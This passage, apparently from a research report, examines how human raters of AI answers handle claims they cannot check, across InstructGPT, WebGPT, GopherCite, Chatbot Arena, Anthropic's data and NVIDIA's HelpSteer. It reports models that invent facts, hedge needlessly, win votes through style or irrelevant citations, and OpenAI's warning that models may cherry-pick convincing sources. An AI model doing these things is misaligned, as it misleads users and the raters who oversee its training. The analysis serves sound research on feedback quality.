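Tying two answers also removes only the comparison between them from the reward model's training data. If a rater ranks nine answers and ties two, 35 of the 36 pairs remain. Each tied answer is still compared with the seven others, and the rater may be just as unsure about the facts in those comparisons.

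Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and didn't use for training data, agreed about 77% of the time. The researchers consider these rates quite high for such a complex task. The rates are some evidence that the raters understood the job in a similar way, but raters who all prefer a confident answer to a hedged one will agree perfectly even if the confident answer is wrong.

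OpenAI chose its training raters by testing whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as its researchers did, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. It also asked which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. It did not test fact-checking separately, though the ranking test may have favoured candidates who spotted errors.

All nineteen raters who answered an anonymous survey about the work agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. This is some evidence that the gaps didn't cause much trouble, but a rater who picks the more convincing answer may never notice a gap.

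### What OpenAI measured

Raters judged whether answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, contained information that wasn't in the supplied text. InstructGPT's answers did so about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%), even though labelers had put helpfulness first when producing its training data. But the raters could check these answers against the text. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings, because OpenAI had first trained InstructGPT on answers written by its contractors.

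The rate of made-up facts applies only to closed-domain prompts, which were about 12% of the test prompts and about 19% of the prompts used to train the reward model. When OpenAI sorted prompts by use, open questions, whose answers depend on facts about the world, made up 12.4%, and closed questions 2.6%. The largest category, at 45.6%, was requests to generate text such as stories, advertisements and emails, which may or may not contain factual claims.

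These shares don't show how many claims the raters were unable to check. OpenAI's sample open questions include who built the Statue of Liberty and how to take the derivative of the sine function, both of which most raters could look up quickly.

OpenAI tested the models' claims about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. When people judged the answers, the models trained by reinforcement learning showed small but significant improvements over GPT-3, except the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

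Automatic scoring, done by AI models trained specifically to judge TruthfulQA answers, made the gains look much larger. By that measure, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful 28% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 71%. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the improvement.

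The researchers concede that the two measurements together capture "only … a small part of what is actually meant by truthfulness". They didn't try to measure honesty, meaning whether the model's statements match its beliefs, because they couldn't tell what it believed. TruthfulQA answers are also easier for human judges to check than much of their ordinary work. Somebody has usually debunked a popular myth in print, but there may be no source that refutes a made-up date in an obscure painter's life.

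### A model that hedged too much

InstructGPT made things up, but it also hedged too much, which is not what we would expect if raters who can't check facts simply reward confidence. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density before allowing that the pumpkin might break. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer and offered several theories, some attributed to unnamed experts.

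Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the model's mistakes, so the prompts don't show how common the mistakes were. The researchers suspect the hedging arose partly because "we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may have tended to favour hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. The printed page contains no such instruction, so raters must have received it elsewhere. The answer about socks is much like the "It's not totally clear" reply that the printed page tells raters to reject. The researchers blame that answer on a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

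They don't report an experiment that would confirm the suspicion, such as training a second model on ratings collected without the instruction. If they are right, though, a short instruction can reverse which style raters prefer without making them any better at checking claims.

Suppose a rater recognises the better answer 20% of the time and otherwise goes by style, and that an instruction to reward humility leads them to pick the confident answer in only 30% of those style-based choices. A confident wrong answer then beats a hedged correct one in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of comparisons. But a confident correct answer beats a needlessly vague one in only 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 44%. The instruction protects users from confident mistakes, but it also leads raters to reject some plain correct answers.

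The reward model probably learned to favor cautious wording in general, and so favored it even on the question about the pumpkin, which didn't need any. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hedging there, since most raters could have answered the question.

OpenAI also told models to answer TruthfulQA questions with "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The models trained by reinforcement learning tended to become truthful but uninformative. The automatic graders were generous, but even they scored the largest model trained without extra pretraining data, a variant of InstructGPT, at 94% for truthfulness and only 59% for answers that were both truthful and informative.

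### What OpenAI has published since

In May 2024, OpenAI released a first draft of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It hadn't yet used the Spec in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation that it already used for RLHF. The draft was therefore a partial successor to the InstructGPT instructions, although it was not a manual for checking a model's claims.

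According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is mainly for a wider group of people, including employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, who want to understand and debate what the company's models should do. Truthfulness is a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions, so the tone of a conversation alone shouldn't lead a model away from the facts. OpenAI also lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. A model is calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. The company cautions that the Spec doesn't cover all of its training or every internal policy, so raters may have other instructions for uncheckable claims.

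OpenAI now uses an AI grader to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 prompts, each with a short rubric explaining what a good response must do. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 passes. By this measure, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use.

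People still decide what counts as a pass. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt, and the team checked the rubrics by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on sample responses. When the two disagreed, the team looked for a mistake in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label. Human judgments get more scrutiny this way than in an ordinary ranking task. But Guo and Wolfe don't list search results among the materials they give the grader, so it may have only the rubric and its own knowledge for judging an unfamiliar claim.

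The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. The same criticism applies to the 2022 instructions, which illustrate "questionable authenticity" with a claim that anyone could quickly refute.

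A rater would also struggle to judge whether a model expresses uncertainty well. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a painter was born in 1871, and the rater finds that the year was 1873. The model may still be perfectly calibrated, since three in ten of its 70% claims should be wrong. To find out, somebody would have to check many of those claims and count how many were right, which a rater looking at a single pair of answers can't do.

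## WebGPT and GopherCite: judging whether quoted evidence supports the answer

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether a passage supports it. OpenAI used this idea in 2021 to build WebGPT, a research version of GPT-3 that could search the web. WebGPT had to quote passages from the pages it read and base its answer on them. Raters saw the answer with its quotations and judged whether the quotations supported its claims. A few months later, DeepMind, the AI lab owned by Google's parent company, tried a similar idea with GopherCite.

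WebGPT and GopherCite are long out of date as AI systems, but their rating instructions are still among the most detailed any lab has published. The instructions turn an open-domain question into something close to a closed-domain task, where everything the rater needs is on the screen.

### WebGPT's seven steps

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, took nearly all their questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each comparison, a rater saw two answers to one question, each with its own references, and followed this procedure:

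1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its relevance and its level of support.
5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful the information is at each level of support, and on coherence.
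7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters had to judge whether the source was reliable, as Google's search raters do, but they didn't have to research the claim itself, which the team thought would be too difficult and subjective.

For the overall rating, OpenAI encouraged raters to use their best judgment while roughly following an order of priority: whether the answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the question, then whether it added helpful information. Raters for InstructGPT's training data had put helpfulness first.

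In the beech hedge example, a WebGPT rater should prefer the answer that says four to ten years if it quotes a gardening society and the five-year answer quotes nothing. But if the five-year answer quotes a nursery's website and the rater trusts the nursery, both answers are supported and both address the question. The rater then compares the extra helpful information and again prefers the answer with the planting schedule.

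A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and OpenAI paid raters by the hour. For most of the project, raters had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, only the overall rating was compulsory. Towards the end, OpenAI also made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every comparison. It removed the flag for bad questions because it thought raters were overusing it.

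OpenAI trained WebGPT's reward model only on the overall ratings. Training it to predict some of the other labels too didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Marking a claim as unsupported therefore affected the model only if it changed the rater's overall rating. Ties counted as half a win for each answer, whereas OpenAI discarded them when it trained InstructGPT.

### Why OpenAI preferred this question

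Nakano and colleagues argue that claims can be too technical, subjective or vague to judge directly, and that raters often need expertise even with a search engine. Comparing a claim with a source is easier, and they also expected it to make raters agree more, because a researcher can write an unambiguous procedure for it. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's training raters. The figures are hard to compare because the two projects used different questions and counted ties differently, but they don't suggest a large gain in consistency.

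To compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which rarely cite anything, the team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters. Their short instructions instead told them to use a search engine to fact-check any claim that wasn't obvious, and warned of "subtly incorrect or fabricated information". The instructions covered ambiguous questions and outdated answers, but not what to do when a search found nothing.

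These raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. Under the detailed procedure, raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers that people wrote using the same browser. The researchers consider the 56% result more meaningful, partly because accuracy is hard to assess without references. They suspected WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 but didn't test this directly, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

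For one small experiment on conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, the researchers labelled answers for accuracy themselves. They counted an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims.

### GopherCite's two labels

GopherCite gave a short answer and one quotation, and its software ensured the quotation matched the source word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters two questions about each answer.

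- Is it *plausible*? The answer must be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It fails if it is off-topic or incoherent, or if it isn't clear that it makes sense as a reply.
- Is it *supported*? The evidence must be enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. The answer fails if the rater needs any further information, or happens to know that it is false.

Plausible in this sense doesn't mean likely to be true. GopherCite was asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines that contain no date, and raters marked the answer plausible but not supported. It was also asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It said strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page saying so. That answer was supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

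A correct answer can also fail if the quoted evidence doesn't fully support it. When asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly named Castleford. Raters marked the answer as unsupported because the quotation mentioned only the rugby team.

The instructions warned raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model and might be deliberate lies. Raters could use only the information in the app, not Google, and had to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, although GopherCite also quoted other websites. The app showed each page's title but not its address.

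An answer that passed both tests beat one that didn't. If that didn't decide the comparison, raters could favour the answer that was more helpful, took less reading or used more fluent English. The instructions also let raters choose "genuinely unsure", for example when the question made no sense.

Under these rules, raters can use their own knowledge to reject an answer, but not to accept one that would otherwise fail. This seems a sensible compromise because it catches falsehoods that raters recognise without letting them approve an answer on a hunch.

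One of the paper's comparisons suggests that raters did read the evidence. The researchers took correct answers to factual questions and attached different quotations from the relevant Wikipedia article. When the quotation was a paragraph that a person had picked out as containing the answer, 83.5% passed both tests. The rate fell to 19.1% with the article's first sentence and 3.5% with a random sentence. The quotation would have made little difference if raters had just approved answers they believed were right. However, the raters were a select group, as only 24 of the first 100 candidates agreed with the researchers often enough to join the pool.

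GopherCite's best versions passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. The researchers also tried substituting "I don't know" for the answers that the reward model scored lowest. When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed. Ratings of support can therefore help determine when a system should decline to answer.

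These percentages come from small sets of 115 and 121 questions. The factual set began with 307, but raters could skip questions, and the researchers kept only those with a rating for every system being compared. If raters tended to skip the harder questions, the 80% is somewhat too high.

Menick and colleagues changed the instructions when they compared GopherCite with answers from Reddit. They merged each GopherCite answer with its quotation to make it look more like a Reddit post, and stopped asking whether the quotation supported the answer. Raters could consider how reliable a linked page seemed from its title or address, but were told not to open it. They were also told that "convincing answers are better" and that an answer should have enough detail to convince them. Because raters had no opportunity to check anything, this comes very close to telling them to reward persuasion.

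### Supported and false

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page saying that the company's slogan is "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer both plausible and supported. GopherCite also claimed that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions that OpenAI also used to test InstructGPT. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and rated only 22.2% both truthful and informative. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than those of Gopher, the model it was built from (22.4% against 31.0%), perhaps partly because Gopher gave uninformative answers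 more often.

WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attributed its improvement over GPT-3 to a preference for reliable sources, which came from both their instructions and Bing's filtering. But WebGPT still sometimes quoted very poor sources. Asked whether a wish made after a dream will come true, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

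Raters can't have believed the Red Bull answer, and the instructions said to reject any answer known to be false. Raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues say the training data hadn't covered metaphor, satire and fiction, and that more attention to these cases could help.

The GopherCite paper also identifies a problem that better raters wouldn't solve. If no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, a model that must quote a source can't support the true answer, but it can easily find the slogan. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had written an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

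### What "according to" adds

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a more exact test. Take a statement s and some source material P. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

"According to P, s."

Their main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). It doesn't give his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the statement is attributable.

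GopherCite's raters had to be convinced that an answer was true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Their raters read a statement as if it began with "according to the source" and confirm only that the source says it. They should therefore accept a statement that correctly reports a mistaken source, as VetScore's annotators should.

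The test also makes raters read more carefully. A statement fails if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context. "According to this page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings" misrepresents a page that describes a slogan, so raters should reject it. But if a page plainly states that lemons cure cancer, an answer that repeats the claim passes.

A true statement is not attributable if it goes beyond the source. In one dataset, a person wrote that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is right, but the source passage doesn't mention it. In another dataset, which contains conversations based on Wikipedia, raters judged only 15.6% of the human-written replies attributable, because the writers had often added their own opinions and experiences.

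Before seeing the source, raters had to say whether they could understand the statement. "He was 25 years old" makes sense only if the conversation has been about Harrison. If a rater could not understand the statement, the task ended without a judgment of whether the source supported it. The researchers hid the source at this stage because raters might otherwise use it to fill in what the statement had left out.

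Rating interpretability before attribution separates unclear statements from unsupported ones, but it can make a bad system look good because the attribution score covers only interpretable answers. Only 43.0% of one small model's answers were interpretable, and raters found 82.6% of those attributable, not far below the best model's 87.9%. Counting all answers, only about 36% of the small model's (0.430 × 0.826) passed both stages, against 87% of the best model's.

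Raters could also flag an item if its text was corrupted or if understanding the source required expert knowledge. A flag removed the item from that rater's queue. Raters could therefore skip an item when they could not judge even whether the source supported the answer, as might happen with a paper on drug metabolism.

The three sets of instructions give different results in some awkward cases.

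| Case | WebGPT | GopherCite | Rashkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence doesn't settle a claim that happens to be true | Unsupported, unless it is common knowledge | Not supported | Not attributable |
| The evidence states something the rater knows is false | Supported, if the rater judges the reference reliable | Not supported | Attributable |
| The source may be poor | The rater judges its trustworthiness | The rater assumes that Wikipedia is correct | Outside the test |
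| The statement makes no sense | The answer loses on coherence | Not plausible | No rating for support |

### How people respond to citations

The raters in these projects were told to compare claims with evidence. On Search Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and simply vote for the answer they prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected between March and May 2025 from visitors in 136 countries.

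The study fitted a model of the same type as a reward model, adding features of the answers such as length and number of cited sources. The coefficient was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for length. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one that is a unit ahead on the study's normalised scale for citations should win σ(0.209) ≈ 55% of votes.

To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers had a language model go through about 800 conversations and judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so a one-unit advantage in either would win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

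Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that reads more pages may both write better answers and cite more sources, including some irrelevant ones. They found some evidence of this, as one model won 63.9% of its comparisons with more search results and 57.6% with fewer. The language model that checked the citations may also have made mistakes. But if voters had checked the citations and cared about the result, we would expect a clear gap between supporting and irrelevant ones, and there was almost none.

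Researchers judging answers about science seem to behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. When one answer's lead in total citations rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. When its citations were spread more evenly over more sources, its chance rose by 1.8 points. The analysis adjusted for answer length and the amount of unique content.

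The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Search Arena counted cited sources, while the later study counted every citation and measured their variety separately. Readers could like a wide range of sources and still dislike seeing the same paper cited in every sentence.

The later study didn't test whether the sources supported the claims. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level training penalized answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, but a reader can notice that without opening a source. Four AI judges preferred varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the judge. The judges had no access to the sources, so they couldn't have been favoring answers because the sources supported them.

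Training on votes like those in Search Arena could therefore teach a model to add citations whether or not they support its claims. WebGPT's procedure guards against this because its raters had the quoted passages and instructions to compare each claim with them.

### What a quotation leaves open

Asking raters whether the quoted evidence supports an answer works best for catching invented claims. If a model makes up a date in a painter's life, it will usually find no source to quote for it, and a rater who knows nothing about painting can see that the date is missing from the quotation. The drawback is that raters treat a true fact that nobody has written down the same way as an invented one.

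Someone must also decide which claims need a source. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without one. When OpenAI announced the system, it said that deciding how obvious a claim must be to need no source was one of the difficult judgment calls it had made. A programmer may be unable to check a claim that a nurse considers common knowledge. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) sorted 6,000 sentences into eight categories and asked people which of two sentences should carry a citation. Stronger models agreed with people's choices more often. Matching those choices could help a model put citations where readers want them, but readers may not want one for a false claim that sounds obvious.

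Source quality is also a problem. GopherCite's raters had to treat Wikipedia as correct, though its designers acknowledge that Wikipedia contains errors and that no list of approved websites would cover every claim. WebGPT's raters judged trustworthiness for themselves, but Nakano and colleagues didn't expect everyone to agree with their standards, and WebGPT seemed to learn little of the nuance in them. They also point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They thought this risk was very low for WebGPT, which could only run searches and follow links.

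Even a good source can mislead if the model selects what to show. OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would "cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing", and said there were already signs of this. Besides training, choosing among many answers can cause it. The largest WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one that raters would probably like best. If 2% of the pages on a subject repeat a myth and each answer relies on a different page, chosen at random, the chance that at least one answer repeats the myth is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If the myth makes the most convincing answer, the reward model will choose it, and the rater won't see the pages that contradict it.

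Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the claim. A rater who sees a study and is then told that several others failed to replicate it can make a much better judgment. Debate might also help with claims that no short quotation can prove, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A model would have to list every president's occupations to support this directly, but in a debate the claim would stand unless the opponent found an exception. They think something stronger would be needed for statistical claims, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". No page is likely to give that figure, so somebody would have to count the articles.

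## Open preference datasets: from no instruction to a correctness scale

WebGPT's raters could compare each claim with a quoted passage. In most preference comparisons, raters see only a question and two answers. Several companies and volunteer projects have published large collections of these comparisons, which anyone can use to train a reward model. Most also published at least part of their instructions to raters, which range from a sentence to many pages.

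### Letting raters decide what is better

Anthropic released one of the first open preference datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a task in which raters chatted with an AI model that offered two responses at every turn. Raters asking for help chose the "more helpful and honest" response, and those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller set it had checked more carefully.

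Anthropic chose its regular raters by reading samples of their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It didn't select them for agreeing with its researchers. When it later compared the raters' choices with the researchers', they picked the same response about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave its raters about a page of instructions, *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023). They define the more helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful". Raters who don't know the topic should "do some light research" or "feel free to skip the task". The example of an unfamiliar topic is a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, so this advice seems intended more for raters who don't understand the request than for raters who can't spot an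 error.

Lambert adapted part of this text from the InstructGPT instructions but left out the requirement that answers be truthful. The page lists two faults that can make an answer unhelpful: promising to do the task without doing it, and inventing an unrequested dialogue between an AI and a human. It also tells raters to watch for answers that break off before the end, but a false answer may have none of these faults.

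Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, have even less guidance. They type any question they like, read answers from two models and vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, published no grading rubric because they thought it would be hard to make so many people apply one consistently. Voters who are unsure can choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

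### How much checking raters did

Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred responses with broken web addresses. The researchers say these are probably among the simplest lies to debunk, since a rater only has to click the link.

The same paper reproduces excerpts from a longer set of instructions, which do ask raters to "fact check the AI" if it makes reasonable-sounding claims that refer to something specific. They warn that the model often makes up facts, websites and statistics, and add, "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!"

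In one example from the instructions, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and a response says that 70% of owners with several pets have this problem and that feeding the animals side by side always works. The instructions explain that the advice is wrong, the statistic is invented and the tone is overconfident. A better response recommends introducing the animals slowly and seeing a professional if there is serious trouble. In another example, a model quotes an exact price for a flight, which the instructions call "a terrible response" because the model had no way to look up fares.

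Anthropic asked raters to fact-check but didn't expect them to do much of it. Basic instructions popped up when raters opened the task, but they had to follow a link to read the longer ones. Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid by the task, which the researchers say encouraged quicker conversations. They don't report how many raters read the longer instructions, or whether those who did were less likely to choose responses with dead links.

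Anthropic's reward model made some errors of the kind we might expect from such ratings. In one test, it strongly preferred the worse of two answers on only three items. In all three, the assistant admitted ignorance in the better answer and sounded sophisticated in the worse one. In one of these items, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the worse one, it gives a detailed explanation, supposedly from a government website, in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.)

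This doesn't prove that the raters' choices trained the reward model to rank confident errors higher. Anthropic's researchers had written the election answers themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text by AI models, so it may just have handled unfamiliar writing badly. Its accuracy on the whole test was 86%, compared with 75% for the average person in another study. Training with human feedback also improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA. But Bai and colleagues suspected that other techniques might be better than human feedback alone at making models honest.

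Chiang and colleagues measured more directly what voters miss. They had graduate students rejudge 160 Chatbot Arena comparisons, carefully fact-checking the answers with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. The researchers attributed most of the students' disagreements to questions with no right answer, and most of the remaining gap between voters and students to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

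Checking also widened the stronger model's lead, though the original voters had already picked the right winner. GPT-4-Turbo beat a small Llama 2 model in 81% of the original votes, but in 89% and 87% of the two students' judgments. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, its share rose from 76% to 83% and 89%.

Each careful judgment took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, checking the roughly 240,000 votes the site had collected by January 2024 would take one person 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

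### Correcting votes for style

Since nobody could check every vote, the website's researchers tried to remove the influence of style afterwards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a strength to each one, much as a reward model fits a score to each answer. The style correction adds measurements of length and formatting. In simplified form, if models A and B have strengths a and b,

P(A's answer wins) = σ( a − b + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting) )

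where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. If voters favour long answers, β₁ comes out positive and accounts for some of the wins by long-winded models. The strengths then estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

This helps when a model has risen in the ranking mainly by writing more, but it can't detect errors. If two answers have the same number of words and bullet points, and one contains a false date, both differences are zero and the formula corrects nothing. The formula also doesn't measure confident wording, and an answer can be much more assertive than its rival without being longer.

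The correction may also penalise good answers, because an answer can be long either from padding or from explaining the subject properly. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), the original work on the website's correction changed the ranking but couldn't establish whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The same study analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. A correction for length and formatting would not remove the effect of vocabulary.

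*RSI Arena* (2026) tried a style correction in a much smaller voting experiment with ten models, where the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. The correction narrowed the range of the models' ratings from 365 points to 208, so style, or something correlated with it, had accounted for much of the apparent difference between them. But the ratings matched the models' progress on benchmarks about equally well before and after the correction (correlations of 0.73 and 0.72). If style had mostly been hiding real differences in ability, we would expect the corrected ratings to match the benchmarks better, though with only ten models this is weak evidence.

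### Putting accuracy first

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, took nearly the opposite approach to Chatbot Arena's and wrote rules for every type of task. Its contributors wrote questions, answered them as if they were the AI assistant, and rated each other's work. The guidelines printed with *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) told contributors that "factual accuracy and helpfulness are first and foremost" when judging an answer.

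OpenAssistant's guidelines tell people writing answers to use only information that credible sources have verified, and to tell the user when something is unverified. People rating an answer's quality are told to research whether it is accurate and to skip it "if you are unable to determine the validity of reply". The list of things to avoid also includes rating an answer when unsure of its accuracy. Lambert's skip rule applies to raters who don't know the topic, while OpenAssistant's also covers raters who know it well but still can't settle a claim after looking it up.

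When ranking several answers, contributors follow a different rule. They place an admission of not knowing below factually correct answers and above incorrect ones. This ordering corrects the mistake Anthropic's reward model made about the election, provided the rater can tell that the detailed answer is wrong.

A rater who can't tell whether a detailed answer is correct has to estimate the probability, q, that it is. Ranking the answer above "I don't know" is right with probability q, and ranking it below is right with probability 1 − q, so the rater makes the fewest mistakes by ranking it above whenever q is more than one half. An answer that seems 60% likely to be true therefore ranks above an honest "I don't know", although it will be false four times in ten. Without any evidence, the rater will probably base the estimate on how reasonable the answer sounds.

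The ranking rules don't repeat the instruction to skip. The ranking page let contributors mark all the answers as factually incorrect, but that option is for someone who has found errors, not for someone whose search found nothing.

### A separate score for correctness

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters score correctness separately from other qualities. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

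*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scores and used about 1,000 raters hired through Scale AI, at least three per answer. Correctness runs from 0 to 4. An answer earns 4 if it is completely accurate, with "no necessary details missing" and no false, misleading or made-up information. It earns 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information, and 0 if everything in it is wrong or it doesn't attempt the task.

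The guidelines also have raters state how confident they are in their correctness score. One of the three options is "Not confident/Unsure", for use "when unable to verify the correctness of key information". This is close to the "cannot tell" label that OpenAI's raters lacked, but a rater who chooses it must still give a score, and the guidelines don't specify which one. The reward models that NVIDIA trained on the data predict the five scores but not confidence, so a 4 from an unsure rater counts as much as a 4 from one who looked everything up.

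*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the same raters' comparisons of answers a few months later. Its guidelines put following the user's instructions first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. Raters "should search the internet when they are unsure about correctness". If a question has no definitive answer, they should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty. If one answer is correct and the other isn't, they should call the correct one "much better".

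NVIDIA gave raters no option for a tie because it wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look harder for differences, though they could declare both answers invalid. Some raters still used the box for explaining their preference to say that the answers were equally good. When two answers seemed tied in every other way, raters were to choose the shorter, a rule that works against the usual advantage of long, detailed answers.

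NVIDIA changed several of these rules for its next dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. For the earlier dataset, NVIDIA had removed prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise.

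HelpSteer3's raters "may use" a search engine to check facts, but only public sources without a paywall, and they may not use AI tools. The paywall rule makes some claims harder to check, because the only evidence for an obscure claim may be in a subscription archive or an academic journal. None of NVIDIA's guidelines specifies how long raters should search. HelpSteer3's raters must explain their choices in writing but leave out the links they used for fact-checking, so readers of the published explanations can't retrace those checks.

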